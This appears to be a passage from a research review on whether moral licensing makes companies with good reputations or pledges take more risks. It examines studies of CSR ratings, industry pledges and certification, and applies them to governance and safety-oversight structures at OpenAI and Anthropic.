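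Nealon illustrates the finding with the oil company BP. In 2008 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, announced that its safety record was among the best in the industry, and BP ran safety training for its staff. In 2010 managers missed warning signs before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people. This case is closer to the worry about AI companies than most examples of licensing are, because the good record and the failure both concern safety. But it is one case, chosen because it ended in disaster. To blame licensing, we'd need reason to think the same managers would have noticed the signs at a company with a worse reputation.

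For *Moral licensing and corporate social responsibility*, Feldmann, Halfina and colleagues (2022) searched for research on the subject published from 2012 to 2021 and found very little. They kept 14 articles, but only two of these supply their evidence that a company's good works lead to misconduct. The two are Ormiston and Wong's study and List and Momeni's experiment on workers who cheated a charitable employer.

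### Companies that beat a social target

A much larger study, *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* by Perkins, Liu and colleagues, looks at what companies do after a good or bad year. The researchers propose that when a company beats its target for social performance, managers think better of the company and therefore of themselves, and then feel free to do less good or more harm. In their account, when the company misses its target, managers feel less moral and try to make up for it. The paper is recent, since its supplement cites an article from the last 2025 issue of *Organization Science*.

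The researchers calculated each company's target from its own past scores and those of its peers, so managers may never have seen the number. The supplement, *Managerial Moral Self-Regulation and the Microfoundations of Corporate Social (Ir)Responsibility*, reports how much the scores changed over the following year for each point by which a company beat or missed its target. Some estimates compare different companies in the same industry, while others use company fixed effects to compare each company only with itself in other years. Both use almost 8,800 yearly records.

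| Position and outcome | Comparing companies | Comparing each company with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Above target: good works | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Above target: harm | +0.51 | +0.96 |
| Below target: good works | +0.22 | +0.39 |
| Below target: harm | −0.43 | −0.77 |

All four results fit the theory and are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they would also appear if managers never reacted to the target, because a very good year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a company behaves the same way every year and deserves a score of 50, but luck moves its score up or down by 10 points. If journalists don't hear about a chemical leak one year, the company might score 60, ten points above its target of 50. The next year it will probably score about 50 again and seem to have become complacent, even though its managers did nothing differently. After an unlucky year, its score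 would probably rise, and it would seem to be making amends.

This is called regression to the mean, and it can also explain why the estimates are larger in the right-hand column. Some companies are above target because they are better than their peers and others because they were lucky, and only the luck disappears the next year. If luck makes up 13% of the typical gap, each point above target will be followed by a fall of 0.13 points. Comparing a company only with itself removes its lasting advantages, so luck makes up more of what is left. Licensing could also make the estimates larger if managers respond to unusual years rather than to a long-standing reputation, but it wouldn't have to.

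Perkins and colleagues also checked their results with a separate index of companies' exposure to bad publicity, which runs from 0 to 100. For every point by which a company was safer than its target, its risk rose by 1.06 points over the next year. They see this as strong support for licensing. But the company's whole advantage disappeared within a year, as it would if the advantage had been luck. A company with a score near zero also can't get much safer, so any large change must be for the worse. Other checks in the supplement change how the target is calculated or which companies count as peers, but none of them removes regression to the mean.

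The best evidence for a psychological effect in these records is that the pattern depends on the chief executive's values, which luck would not obviously explain. After beating a target, companies cut their good works more if their chief executives valued achievement, independence and control. Harm also rose more at these companies, though this result was weaker (p = 0.086).

The pattern was also weaker at companies with many short-term investors, who may leave managers less freedom to act on their feelings. For harm, the estimate was 1.09 at companies with no such investors. If the researchers measured ownership as a share from 0 to 1, the estimate falls only to about 0.94 when short-term investors hold 20% of the shares. Most of the pattern therefore remains at that level of ownership, even if these investors weaken it only by restraining managers who feel licensed. Companies that attract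 short-term investors may also differ from others, for unrelated reasons, in how stable their scores are.

A better study would compare companies that narrowly won an award for social responsibility with companies that narrowly missed it. Luck would have helped both groups about equally, so a later difference in harm would be much harder to explain by regression to the mean.

### Managers who hear that their company did well

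Experiments avoid the problem of regression to the mean by randomly assigning who hears good news. In the first of six experiments by Perkins and colleagues, 415 people were told that a company had beaten its social target, that it had missed the target, or nothing about its performance. They then decided how much to donate and how much to pollute. Those told that the company had beaten its target averaged 43.5 on the pollution measure, compared with 35.8 for those told nothing, an effect size of about 0.34. Donations were almost the same in both groups. Pollution harms the public, as an AI company's release of a dangerous model would.

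The other experiments do not support the idea that good news leads to harm. In one, 81 people imagined being chief executive of three companies in turn. They rated themselves as more moral after the company beat its target (6.7 on average) than in the neutral case (5.4). They then spent less of the budget on good works, as licensing predicts, but were no more willing to use a cheap supplier with questionable practices.

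The instructions had mentioned that good works compete with other priorities, such as product development, so participants whose company was already beating its social target could reasonably have concluded that the money was needed elsewhere. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 88 people and more neutral wording, and found no overall drop in good works. They did find a drop among participants who decided on good works before choosing a supplier, but they had not planned that analysis.

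Three more experiments skipped the company's performance and directly led people to feel more or less moral.

| Experiment | Participants | Good works after good news or a boost to self-image | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company beats target | 415 | No clear change | More |
| Three companies in turn | 81 | Less | No clear change |
| Same, with neutral wording | 88 | No clear change | No clear change |
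| Self-image, managers | 235 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Self-image, students | 689 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Self-image, revised wording | 287 | Less | Less |

The last experiment had no neutral group, so its results compare people led to feel very moral with people led to feel less so. The first group spent less on good works, which could be licensing, cleansing by the second group, or both. The first group was also 0.40 standard deviations less willing to use the questionable supplier. This is moral consistency, and the effect is larger than the increase in pollution in the first experiment.

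In the company records, beating a target changed harm more than it changed good works. In the experiments, harm rose in only one of six attempts. The psychological chain therefore doesn't explain the strongest result in the records, which makes regression to the mean a more likely explanation. Perkins and colleagues conclude that moral self-regulation is more consistent in good works than in harm.

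Ferguson and colleagues found the reverse across laboratory experiments, where licensing was reliable only for harmful acts. The two results therefore conflict on whether praise is more likely to lead a manager to accept a short safety test when she sees it as doing less good or when she sees it as doing harm.

### When the harm comes first

Companies may also do good because they have already done harm. Kotchen and Moon (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested this with ratings of nearly 3,000 US companies from 1991 to 2005. The ratings consist of about 80 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company supports housing or has a tax dispute. Kotchen and Moon counted the good and bad items separately and asked whether more harm in one year predicted more good works in the next.

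Kotchen and Moon found that for every standard deviation of extra harm, companies did 0.19 standard deviations more good the following year. The figure fell to 0.10 when each company was compared only with itself. They called the relationship causal in their 2011 draft, but that word does not appear in the published abstract. The link was especially strong in industries such as chemicals and cars, where the public watches for harm. It also held within some areas; for example, companies with worse environmental records later did more for the environment.

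Donations made in response to past harm can easily look like licensing. Suppose an oil company pollutes heavily every year and starts giving to schools after a bad spill in 2000. A researcher who compares its 2001 donations with its 2002 pollution will see a good deed followed by harm, even though the company would have polluted just as much without donating.

A rough calculation shows how large this false signal could be. Suppose harm in one year has a correlation of 0.8 with harm the next year, and so 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with harm two years later. If the only link between harm and good works is the 0.19 that Kotchen and Moon found, then

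correlation between good works and next year's harm ≈ 0.19 × 0.64 = 0.12

The 0.8 is invented, but conduct at large companies probably doesn't change much from year to year, so some of the link Ormiston and Wong found could arise this way. To rule that out, a study has to account for harm from before the good works.

Gilroy's *Corporate social responsibility* (2016) describes research by Charles Kang, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal that accounts more carefully for the order of events. They followed more than 4,500 companies for up to 19 years and allowed good works, harm and financial performance each to depend on past values of the others. Their results often fit what they call penance, in which companies do good after doing harm. They found no support for insurance, in which companies do good to protect themselves from the consequences of later harm. The question isn't settled, because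 another study that Kotchen and Moon cite, by Dylan Minor, found evidence that good works act as insurance.

Researchers could use Hurricane Katrina to study how companies responded to a disaster they had not caused. According to Kotchen and Moon, Muller and Kräussl found that companies with poor social reputations lost more stock market value after the hurricane and were also more likely to donate to the relief effort. Guilt or concern about the share price may have motivated these donations.

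A company that makes amends for one problem by doing good elsewhere may leave the original problem unfixed. Kotchen and Moon found that companies with governance problems, such as a badly run board, did more good in most other areas but hardly improved their governance. An AI company criticized for weak board oversight might fund outside safety research and leave the board as it was. The research might be valuable, but it wouldn't give anyone more power to stop a dangerous release.

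Company size is another reason why good works and harm go together. A company with 100,000 employees has more charity programmes than one with 1,000, and also more chances to break the law. According to Bouzzine and Lueg, large companies are also harder to monitor because many units make their decisions. All the main studies therefore adjust for size, but adjusting for staff or sales may not be enough. For example, research by Strike, Gao and Bansal, cited by Kotchen and Moon, found that companies that operate in many countries do more good and more harm.

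Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as industry or, roughly, fame. This cut Kotchen and Moon's estimate almost in half, so those differences probably account for much of the original link. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of changes within a company, such as an expansion into ten new countries, which may lead it to start more charities and have more accidents in the same few years.

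The ratings of good works may be poor. Kotchen and Moon cite an evaluation by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel of the environmental ratings used in their study. It found that the items recording bad conduct summarized past pollution well, but that the items recording good conduct didn't predict later environmental performance. Some of the good works may therefore have been little more than publicity. This could hide a real licensing effect, because an empty good work gives managers less reason to feel moral. It could also make licensing appear where there is none, if companies that expect trouble invest in publicity beforehand.

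### Lenient prosecutors

A good record could also lead a company to take more risks for the practical reason that it expects smaller fines if caught. Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied penalties under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a US law against bribing foreign officials. Companies with better records of social responsibility paid about $2 million less in fines. Their bribes weren't measurably different from those of other companies, and they didn't cooperate more with investigators, so neither factor explains the smaller fines. Hong and Liskovich attribute them to a halo effect, in which prosecutors' good general impression of a company influences their judgement of a particular crime.

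A company that expected this discount might find it worthwhile to break the law more often. Suppose a bribe would bring in $10 million and there is a 50% chance of being caught. If the fine is $21 million, the expected fine is $10.5 million and the bribe loses money on average. With a $2 million discount, the expected fine falls to $9.5 million and the bribe becomes profitable. Managers don't need to feel virtuous to make this calculation, and they may know that bribery is wrong.

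This resembles the reputational explanation of licensing that Rotella and colleagues favour, since in both cases people expect leniency because of their record. The difference is that a company can work out the benefit in advance and do good in order to get it. Hong and Liskovich looked only at companies that had already been caught, so their result shows that prosecutors are lenient, but not that companies know this or commit more crimes because of it. Leniency from prosecutors also does not necessarily spare a company all the costs. Kang, Germann and Grewal found that good works did not undo the financial damage from earlier harm.

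AI companies could benefit from a similar halo. If a model causes harm, a regulator may be more inclined to treat it as an honest mistake when the developer has a safety mission than when it is an ordinary competitor. A developer that expected this leniency could spend less on testing. Fixed penalties would remove much of the incentive to do so, because the regulator's impression of the company would no longer affect the fine. They would do less to deter a manager who cuts testing because she feels she works for a good company.

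## Studies of pledges, certification and mission-bound legal forms

Companies that signed public pledges are a closer match for a company with a mission lock than rated companies are, because a charter is largely a promise and ratings mostly cover what a company has already done. Researchers have studied four groups of signers: chemical companies, members of a United Nations programme, large US companies that promised to serve more than their shareholders, and banks that promised to help bring carbon emissions down to net zero. Before signing, all four groups had worse records than other companies on at least one important measure. Afterwards, the chemical companies and the members of the UN programme did worse relative to non-signers, while the other two groups changed little.

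### Why signers might behave badly

Suppose companies that signed a safety pledge break more rules than companies that didn't. This could be selection, meaning that companies with bad records are keener to sign because they need a better name. The pledge could be an empty promise that the signers never meant to keep. Or signing could have given managers a license to be less careful. Records from before the pledge help to separate these explanations, as some invented numbers of violations per company show:

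| Group | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar companies that didn't sign | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Signers, if worse companies sign up | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| Signers, if the promise is empty | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Signers, if signing loosens conduct | 10 | 9 | −1 |

All the companies improve, perhaps because regulators became stricter. Someone who looked only at the later year would blame the pledge most in the second row, where it changed nothing. Signing does harm only in the last row, where signers improve by less than similar companies do:

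(9 − 10) − (8 − 10) = 1 extra violation

Even this pattern doesn't prove moral licensing. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that joining a voluntary programme can work as insurance, because after an accident a company can cite its membership as evidence that it took care. Managers who expect this protection may deliberately make less effort, just as they may when they expect prosecutors to be lenient. Conversely, if signers and non-signers change by the same amount, restraint among signers may have offset some licensing.

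### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt its ten principles and six codes of practice. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

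King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other US chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the EPA. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Of about 1,500 companies, 130 were members in 1990. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. However, many had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so they may not have joined to hide a bad record.

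Before 1990, members and non-members cut their emissions at about the same rate. The next table shows how much faster each group cut them after the programme began, in percentage points per year.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Each company with itself over time | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Between plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Each plant with itself over time | +19.3 | +10.7 |

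Members fell behind non-members in all four comparisons, by more than chance would easily explain. But they kept cutting emissions at least as fast as before, so signing weakened their efforts only if they would otherwise have sped up as much as non-members did. King and Lenox suggest that critics may instead have turned their attention to companies outside the programme, in which case Responsible Care led non-members to improve without making members worse.

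Companies that joined late or left early provide a more direct test of the effect of signing. King and Lenox found no significant change in these companies' progress when they joined or left, but too few did so to settle the question.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried harder to remove the effect of selection. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for factors that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but shouldn't otherwise affect pollution at a given plant. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, which makes its Louisiana plant more likely to be in the programme, even without local pressure there. Any effect of the New Jersey pressure on pollution in Louisiana should then come through the programme.

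With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. This is the best evidence from the four pledges that signing made conduct worse.

The estimate depends on the factors used to predict membership, one of which was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began. If companies that had belonged by then had older plants that were harder to clean up, the estimate could include the effect of the plants' age as well as that of the programme.

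The result also changed a good deal between versions of the paper. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Without correcting for selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership was associated with about 20% more pollution. Correcting for selection, which explained most of the difference between members and non-members, reduced the figure to between 3% and 5%. Their main estimate was compatible with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

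The draft also reports that joining raised pollution more at plants that had been cleaner. This fits moral licensing, since managers of clean plants have more to feel good about. But the same pattern would also appear if dirty plants learned more from other members or faced more pressure from them.

### Members of the UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a chief executive only has to send a letter of support. Members report on their own progress, and the UN doesn't check these reports. Until 2009 a company could go four years without filing a report before the UN removed it from the list. Critics call the result "bluewashing", after the blue of the UN flag.

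Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, followed 2,950 US companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined the UN Global Compact. Their ratings, which work like those Kotchen and Moon used, counted up to 11 "concerns" per company, such as hazardous waste or doing business in Burma, and separately counted "strengths", such as a recycling programme. The companies that joined already had more of both than the others before they joined.

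After joining, members' concerns rose by 0.71 standard deviations relative to non-members, or about one extra concern for every two members. The rise was 0.49 standard deviations when Berliner and Prakash compared members only with companies of similar size and profits, and 0.36 when they also matched companies by sector. Members' strengths increased too, by 1.45 standard deviations in the main comparison.

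Berliner and Prakash think members shirked by taking cheap, visible steps and avoiding expensive ones. Shirking explains the recycling programmes, but by itself it would only have left members' concerns in line with non-members'. Something else must have made concerns rise faster among members, possibly moral licensing or the insurance that King and Lenox describe.

The rise could also come from measuring growth in absolute numbers. Suppose members start with an average of 2 concerns and non-members with 0.4, and both numbers then grow by a quarter. Members gain 0.5 concerns and non-members 0.1, so joining seems to have added 0.4 concerns even though it had no effect. Berliner and Prakash also measured proportional growth, which avoids this problem, and found that members' concerns rose by about 18% relative to non-members, a marginally significant result. With only 42 members, this is weak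 evidence that joining made companies behave worse.

Another worry is that raters may notice more of a member's failings because joining the Compact attracts attention. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that members received more scrutiny of their strengths, but not clearly more of their concerns.

### Signatories of the Business Roundtable statement

The Business Roundtable is a group of chief executives who lead many of the largest US companies. Since 1997 it had held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement in which they promised to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well.

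*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatories with 3,961 other publicly traded companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the signatories in size, profitability and other respects. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have at least one penalty for breaking federal rules in a given year, and 10.8 points more likely when only environmental rules were counted.

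Between 2018 and 2020 the overall gap narrowed by 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. Companies with worse records were more likely to sign, and signing seems to have changed little. However, the data are compatible with anything from a narrowing of about 16 points to a widening of about 9, so they can't rule out a modest licensing effect. The signatories' carbon emissions fell by about 12% relative to similar companies, which is the opposite of what licensing predicts. But their emissions per dollar of revenue didn't improve, so they probably just produced less.

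Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research by Bebchuk and Tallarita, who found that almost none of the chief executives who signed the statement had asked their boards to approve it. A chief executive who expected it to change the company's strategy would presumably have asked. This supports the view that the statement was an empty promise. It also makes licensing by the statement less likely, though a chief executive might still feel proud of signing something that has no effect.

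Dammann and Lawrence (2024) is more favourable to the signatories. It found that signatories had better ratings than other companies for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Raghunandan and Rajgopal argue that companies earn such ratings by disclosing a lot rather than by behaving well. Leaving Russia is harder to dismiss, because it could cost a company money. But neither result shows that signing the statement changed what companies did, since they might have behaved the same way without it.

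### Banks with net-zero commitments

More than 138 banks, with over 40% of the world's banking assets, joined the Net Zero Banking Alliance. They pledged that the activities they finance would reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. Within 18 months of joining, each bank had to set targets for 2030 or sooner and name its priority industries, such as oil and gas or steel.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses confidential loan records to compare European banks that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with those that didn't. Before joining, members were larger and lent more to polluting industries such as mining. After joining, they did not reduce lending to the industries they had targeted for decarbonization by more than other banks. The data rule out a relative cut of more than 2.6%. Members also didn't charge polluters higher interest rates or expand their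 lending to renewable power projects by more than other banks.

Sastry and colleagues also studied the companies that borrowed from member banks, because banks sometimes argue that they can do more good by continuing to lend to polluters and pressing them to change. These companies were no more likely to set a climate target after their bank joined, and did not cut their emissions more than other companies did.

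Sastry and colleagues concluded that the commitments led to no meaningful change in what the banks did, although members' ratings for environmental and social conduct improved substantially after they joined. If moral licensing were at work, that praise should have made bankers feel freer to lend to polluters, so the result is mild evidence against it. Selection and an empty promise can explain the findings in this case too, without licensing.

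### What monitoring and penalties changed

In 2005 Responsible Care began to require outside certification. According to Berliner and Prakash, later research by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. Certification gives managers another reason to feel virtuous, so it might have made matters worse if moral licensing had been the main problem. The improvement suggests that the main problem was a lack of outside checks, although those checks may simply have outweighed some licensing.

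King and Lenox contrast the early Responsible Care program with the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute's members knew that a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, a researcher whom King and Lenox cite, considers the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox conclude that penalties may need to come from people who are independent of the industry and well informed about each company. Trustees of a benefit trust who hear about a new AI model only from management would be independent but not well informed.

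Outside checks don't always work. Berliner and Prakash describe research on ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. In the US, plants that adopted it complied better with the Clean Air Act, but a study of British plants found no improvement in compliance. Programmes without strong penalties can also succeed. Companies that joined one such programme, a voluntary one run by the EPA, cut their toxic pollution by more than companies that didn't.

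A strict pledge may also attract fewer signers. In 2022 some US banks threatened to leave the net-zero alliance over tougher rules on fossil fuels. Sustainable Investor reported that members later voted to loosen the rules, and Trellis reported that the alliance closed in October 2025. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties rivals can impose on each other, so an industry group may not be allowed to punish its members. A company that writes penalties into its own charter avoids that legal problem, and so do AI companies whose voluntary commitments let outsiders check them. But a charter that directors can easily amend could weaken as the alliance did.

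### Benefit corporations, B Corps and foundation-owned companies

These four pledges did not change who controlled a company, as some mission locks do, so the findings on pledges apply best to charters that nobody can enforce. None of these studies compares companies by legal form, so they do not show whether a legally binding mission makes rule-breaking or risk-taking more or less common.

Certified B Corps and foundation-owned companies would be especially useful for answering that question, in addition to public benefit corporations. The nonprofit B Lab has checked Certified B Corps against its social and environmental standards. In a foundation-owned company, such as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, a foundation holds most of the votes.

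With B Corps, selection probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction from the pledges. B Lab is supposed to turn away companies that don't meet its standards, so certified companies should look better than average even if certification changes nothing, and this could hide a licensing effect. Suppose companies average 6 violations a year before certification, ordinary companies average 10, and certification adds 1. The certified companies would then average 7, and certification would still appear to help. As with awards for social responsibility, it would be fairer to compare companies that narrowly passed with companies that narrowly failed.

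Public benefit corporations that began as ordinary companies are easier to test because they have a record from before the change. But a company may change its legal form just as it raises money or starts to grow quickly, and either could lead it to take more risks. Researchers would therefore need to compare it with companies that raised similar amounts at the same stage without adopting a public purpose.

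Researchers can rarely make a useful comparison of a company before and after it became foundation-owned, since many founders handed over their shares decades ago. Foundation ownership also changes more than the mission. A foundation that doesn't plan to sell its shares puts less pressure on managers for quick profits, which could make them more careful. It also protects them from a hostile takeover, which could make them complacent. If these companies turned out unusually safe or reckless, researchers would still need to show that a sense of moral purpose was the reason.

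### Nonprofits and the halo effect

Research on nonprofits is relevant here because a nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. De Bruin Cardoso and colleagues have proposed an "NGO halo effect", in which the belief that a non-governmental organization and its people are good makes misconduct there easier. This is close to vicarious licensing, and it also resembles the reassurance that Kaiser found in companies with diversity policies, because colleagues and donors may not look for wrongdoing in an organization they admire.

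A scandal at a charity is not enough to show moral licensing. Selection could also explain it, since some people may join charities because they expect to be trusted with money or vulnerable people. A small charity may also have no internal auditor, and the same staff might misbehave just as often at a small business without one.

A better test would use organizations that do the same work, such as charitable and commercial hospitals. Researchers could remind a random half of the nurses at each type of hospital of their employer's purpose, then ask all the nurses how serious it is to falsify a safety record. If the reminder made only the charitable hospitals' nurses more lenient, that would support the halo effect. To find out whether the reminder also affects conduct, researchers would have to check real safety records.

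## Case histories of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than the companies that signed pledges, because their mission locks change who holds power. Two companies are too few for a statistical comparison, and nobody knows how either would have behaved under an ordinary charter. But both have made many decisions in public and given reasons for them. If moral licensing influenced those decisions, people at the companies should sometimes have treated the mission or the legal structure as a reason to accept a risk. They might rely on moral credits, saying that the company has already given up a lot for safety, or on moral credentials, saying that a company like theirs wouldn't release an unsafe model.

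Such words wouldn't prove licensing, since the speaker might be right, or might have decided on other grounds and wanted an excuse. Their absence would prove even less, because companies word their public statements carefully and few internal messages become public. Critics pick the decisions that look worst, so a fair reading has to include decisions in which the companies gave something up.

### Who controls OpenAI

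The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has controlled OpenAI's business in its present form since October 2025. As Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the foundation appoints all of the business's directors and can veto major transactions. Investors have no say in who sits on the foundation's board. On questions of safety and security, the business's directors must ignore investors' interests.

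According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place decides whether a model is safe enough, on the advice of an internal group. The committee therefore has to step in to stop a release that management wants.

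Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. The committee therefore provides some restraint, although the public doesn't know how long the delays were or what prompted them.

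The committee's independence is less certain. After the restructuring, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) lists a condition that gave the foundation a year to find a second director who was not on the business's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who is only an observer on that board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Her concern is about money, and it would apply equally to directors who took no pride in the mission.

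Investors cannot vote to remove OpenAI's lock. The more likely way to weaken it is for OpenAI to renegotiate with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who set conditions on the 2025 restructuring. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement so that it could sell shares to the public.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the securities filing for that sale, states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. The trustees appoint their own successors. The seven founders jointly own a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which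 lets them choose the other three directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

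At Anthropic too, the decision to release a model starts with management. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' AI poses the risk anyway (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

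It is less clear who can end Anthropic's trust, because the rules seem to have changed. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that, before the company went public, let a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and dismiss the directors it had appointed. They expected this to discourage trustees from defying investors. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If ending the trust takes a supermajority that includes the founders' special share, outside investors can no longer do it alone.

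| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four, the founders three |
| Who normally approves a release | Chief executive or a stand-in | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop it | The foundation's safety committee | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| Who can remove the lock | Investors cannot; changes involve two attorneys general | Before the share sale, a supermajority of stockholders; now, it seems, founders and employees together |

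This change protects the trust from investors who want quicker profits, but gives more power to the people most likely to feel licensed by the mission. A founder who wrote Anthropic's charter has far more reason to feel virtuous about it than an investor who bought shares last week. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That description may be true, and it presents the founders' good character as a reason to trust them with power, though not yet as a reason to accept any particular risk.

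Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake. For a founder with 240 million shares, worth about $21 billion at the price on the second day of trading, the pledge amounts to about $17 billion. The founders would still keep control, because the special share keeps its votes however few ordinary shares they own. The pledge could also license the founders prospectively, before they fulfil it.

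### OpenAI's board crisis of 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Four days later Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

Whether the dispute was about safety is unclear, though critics often cite this as proof that the lock did not work. According to Fried and Reiter, safety was apparently part of the reason for the dismissal, but an independent review that Stokel-Walker cites found a breakdown in trust instead.

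If licensing had driven the revolt, the staff might have argued that a company with such a good mission didn't need a board that could dismiss its chief executive. Neither the board's stated reason nor the review's finding is related to that argument. Employees with OpenAI shares also had a simpler motive, since the dismissal nearly destroyed the business. Some of them may have trusted Altman because they were proud of OpenAI, but staff at an ordinary company might have backed a popular chief executive just as strongly.

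Fried and Reiter instead conclude that people appointed to guard a mission can do too much as well as too little. Their other example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors could overrule the owner, Unilever, to protect the ice-cream company's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would stop licensing its ice cream to an Israeli firm. Unilever responded by giving that firm permanent rights to sell it, which secured the sales the directors had wanted to end. At OpenAI, several safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors, and Fried and Reiter think the company may have become less safe.

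If they are right, a mission lock can increase risk even if nobody feels entitled to take more risk. OpenAI's directors used the lock to try to restrain management, but failed. That would be an argument against the lock's design, but it isn't evidence of moral licensing.

### The restructuring and the word "safely"

OpenAI originally capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it announced plans to restructure, and the following spring a group of former employees, Nobel laureates and law professors asked state attorneys general to block the plans. Nisan Stiennon, one of the former employees, said that "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed" (quoted by NBC DFW). In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It defended the plan in terms of its mission, describing a vision of AI "that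 benefits all of humanity, not just a few".

The final version of OpenAI's restructuring removed the cap on profits and gave the foundation 26% of the business, a stake now worth almost $200 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the first proposal, mainly because of the new rules on safety decisions.

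In its letter, OpenAI uses its mission to justify a corporate structure. In the published part that defends the nonprofit's role, the company doesn't argue that a dangerous model is acceptable because it means well. If licensing occurred, the most likely source is the foundation's money, because people at OpenAI could feel that a charity with almost $200 billion makes up for weaker control over the business.

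One later finding fits this. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found several new employees working on the foundation's grants and general operations, but no public evidence of any dedicated to overseeing the business. Similarly, in Kotchen and Moon's data, badly governed companies did more good in most areas but did little about their governance. But the hiring may also reflect that grant officers are easier to recruit than people who can challenge an AI developer's decisions, and the restructuring has an obvious commercial explanation, because investors prefer uncapped returns.

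OpenAI also changed how it describes its mission. In earlier tax filings, it said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing to make a financial return. The filing for 2024 left out both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Critics saw this as an admission that OpenAI now put profit first. But the new wording is close to that of OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also defines the mission without the word "safely".

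Dropping a promise would also be an unusual result of licensing. A promise to be safe should license people most while they can still point to it, so removing the word would weaken the license. If the edit means anything, mission drift explains it better.

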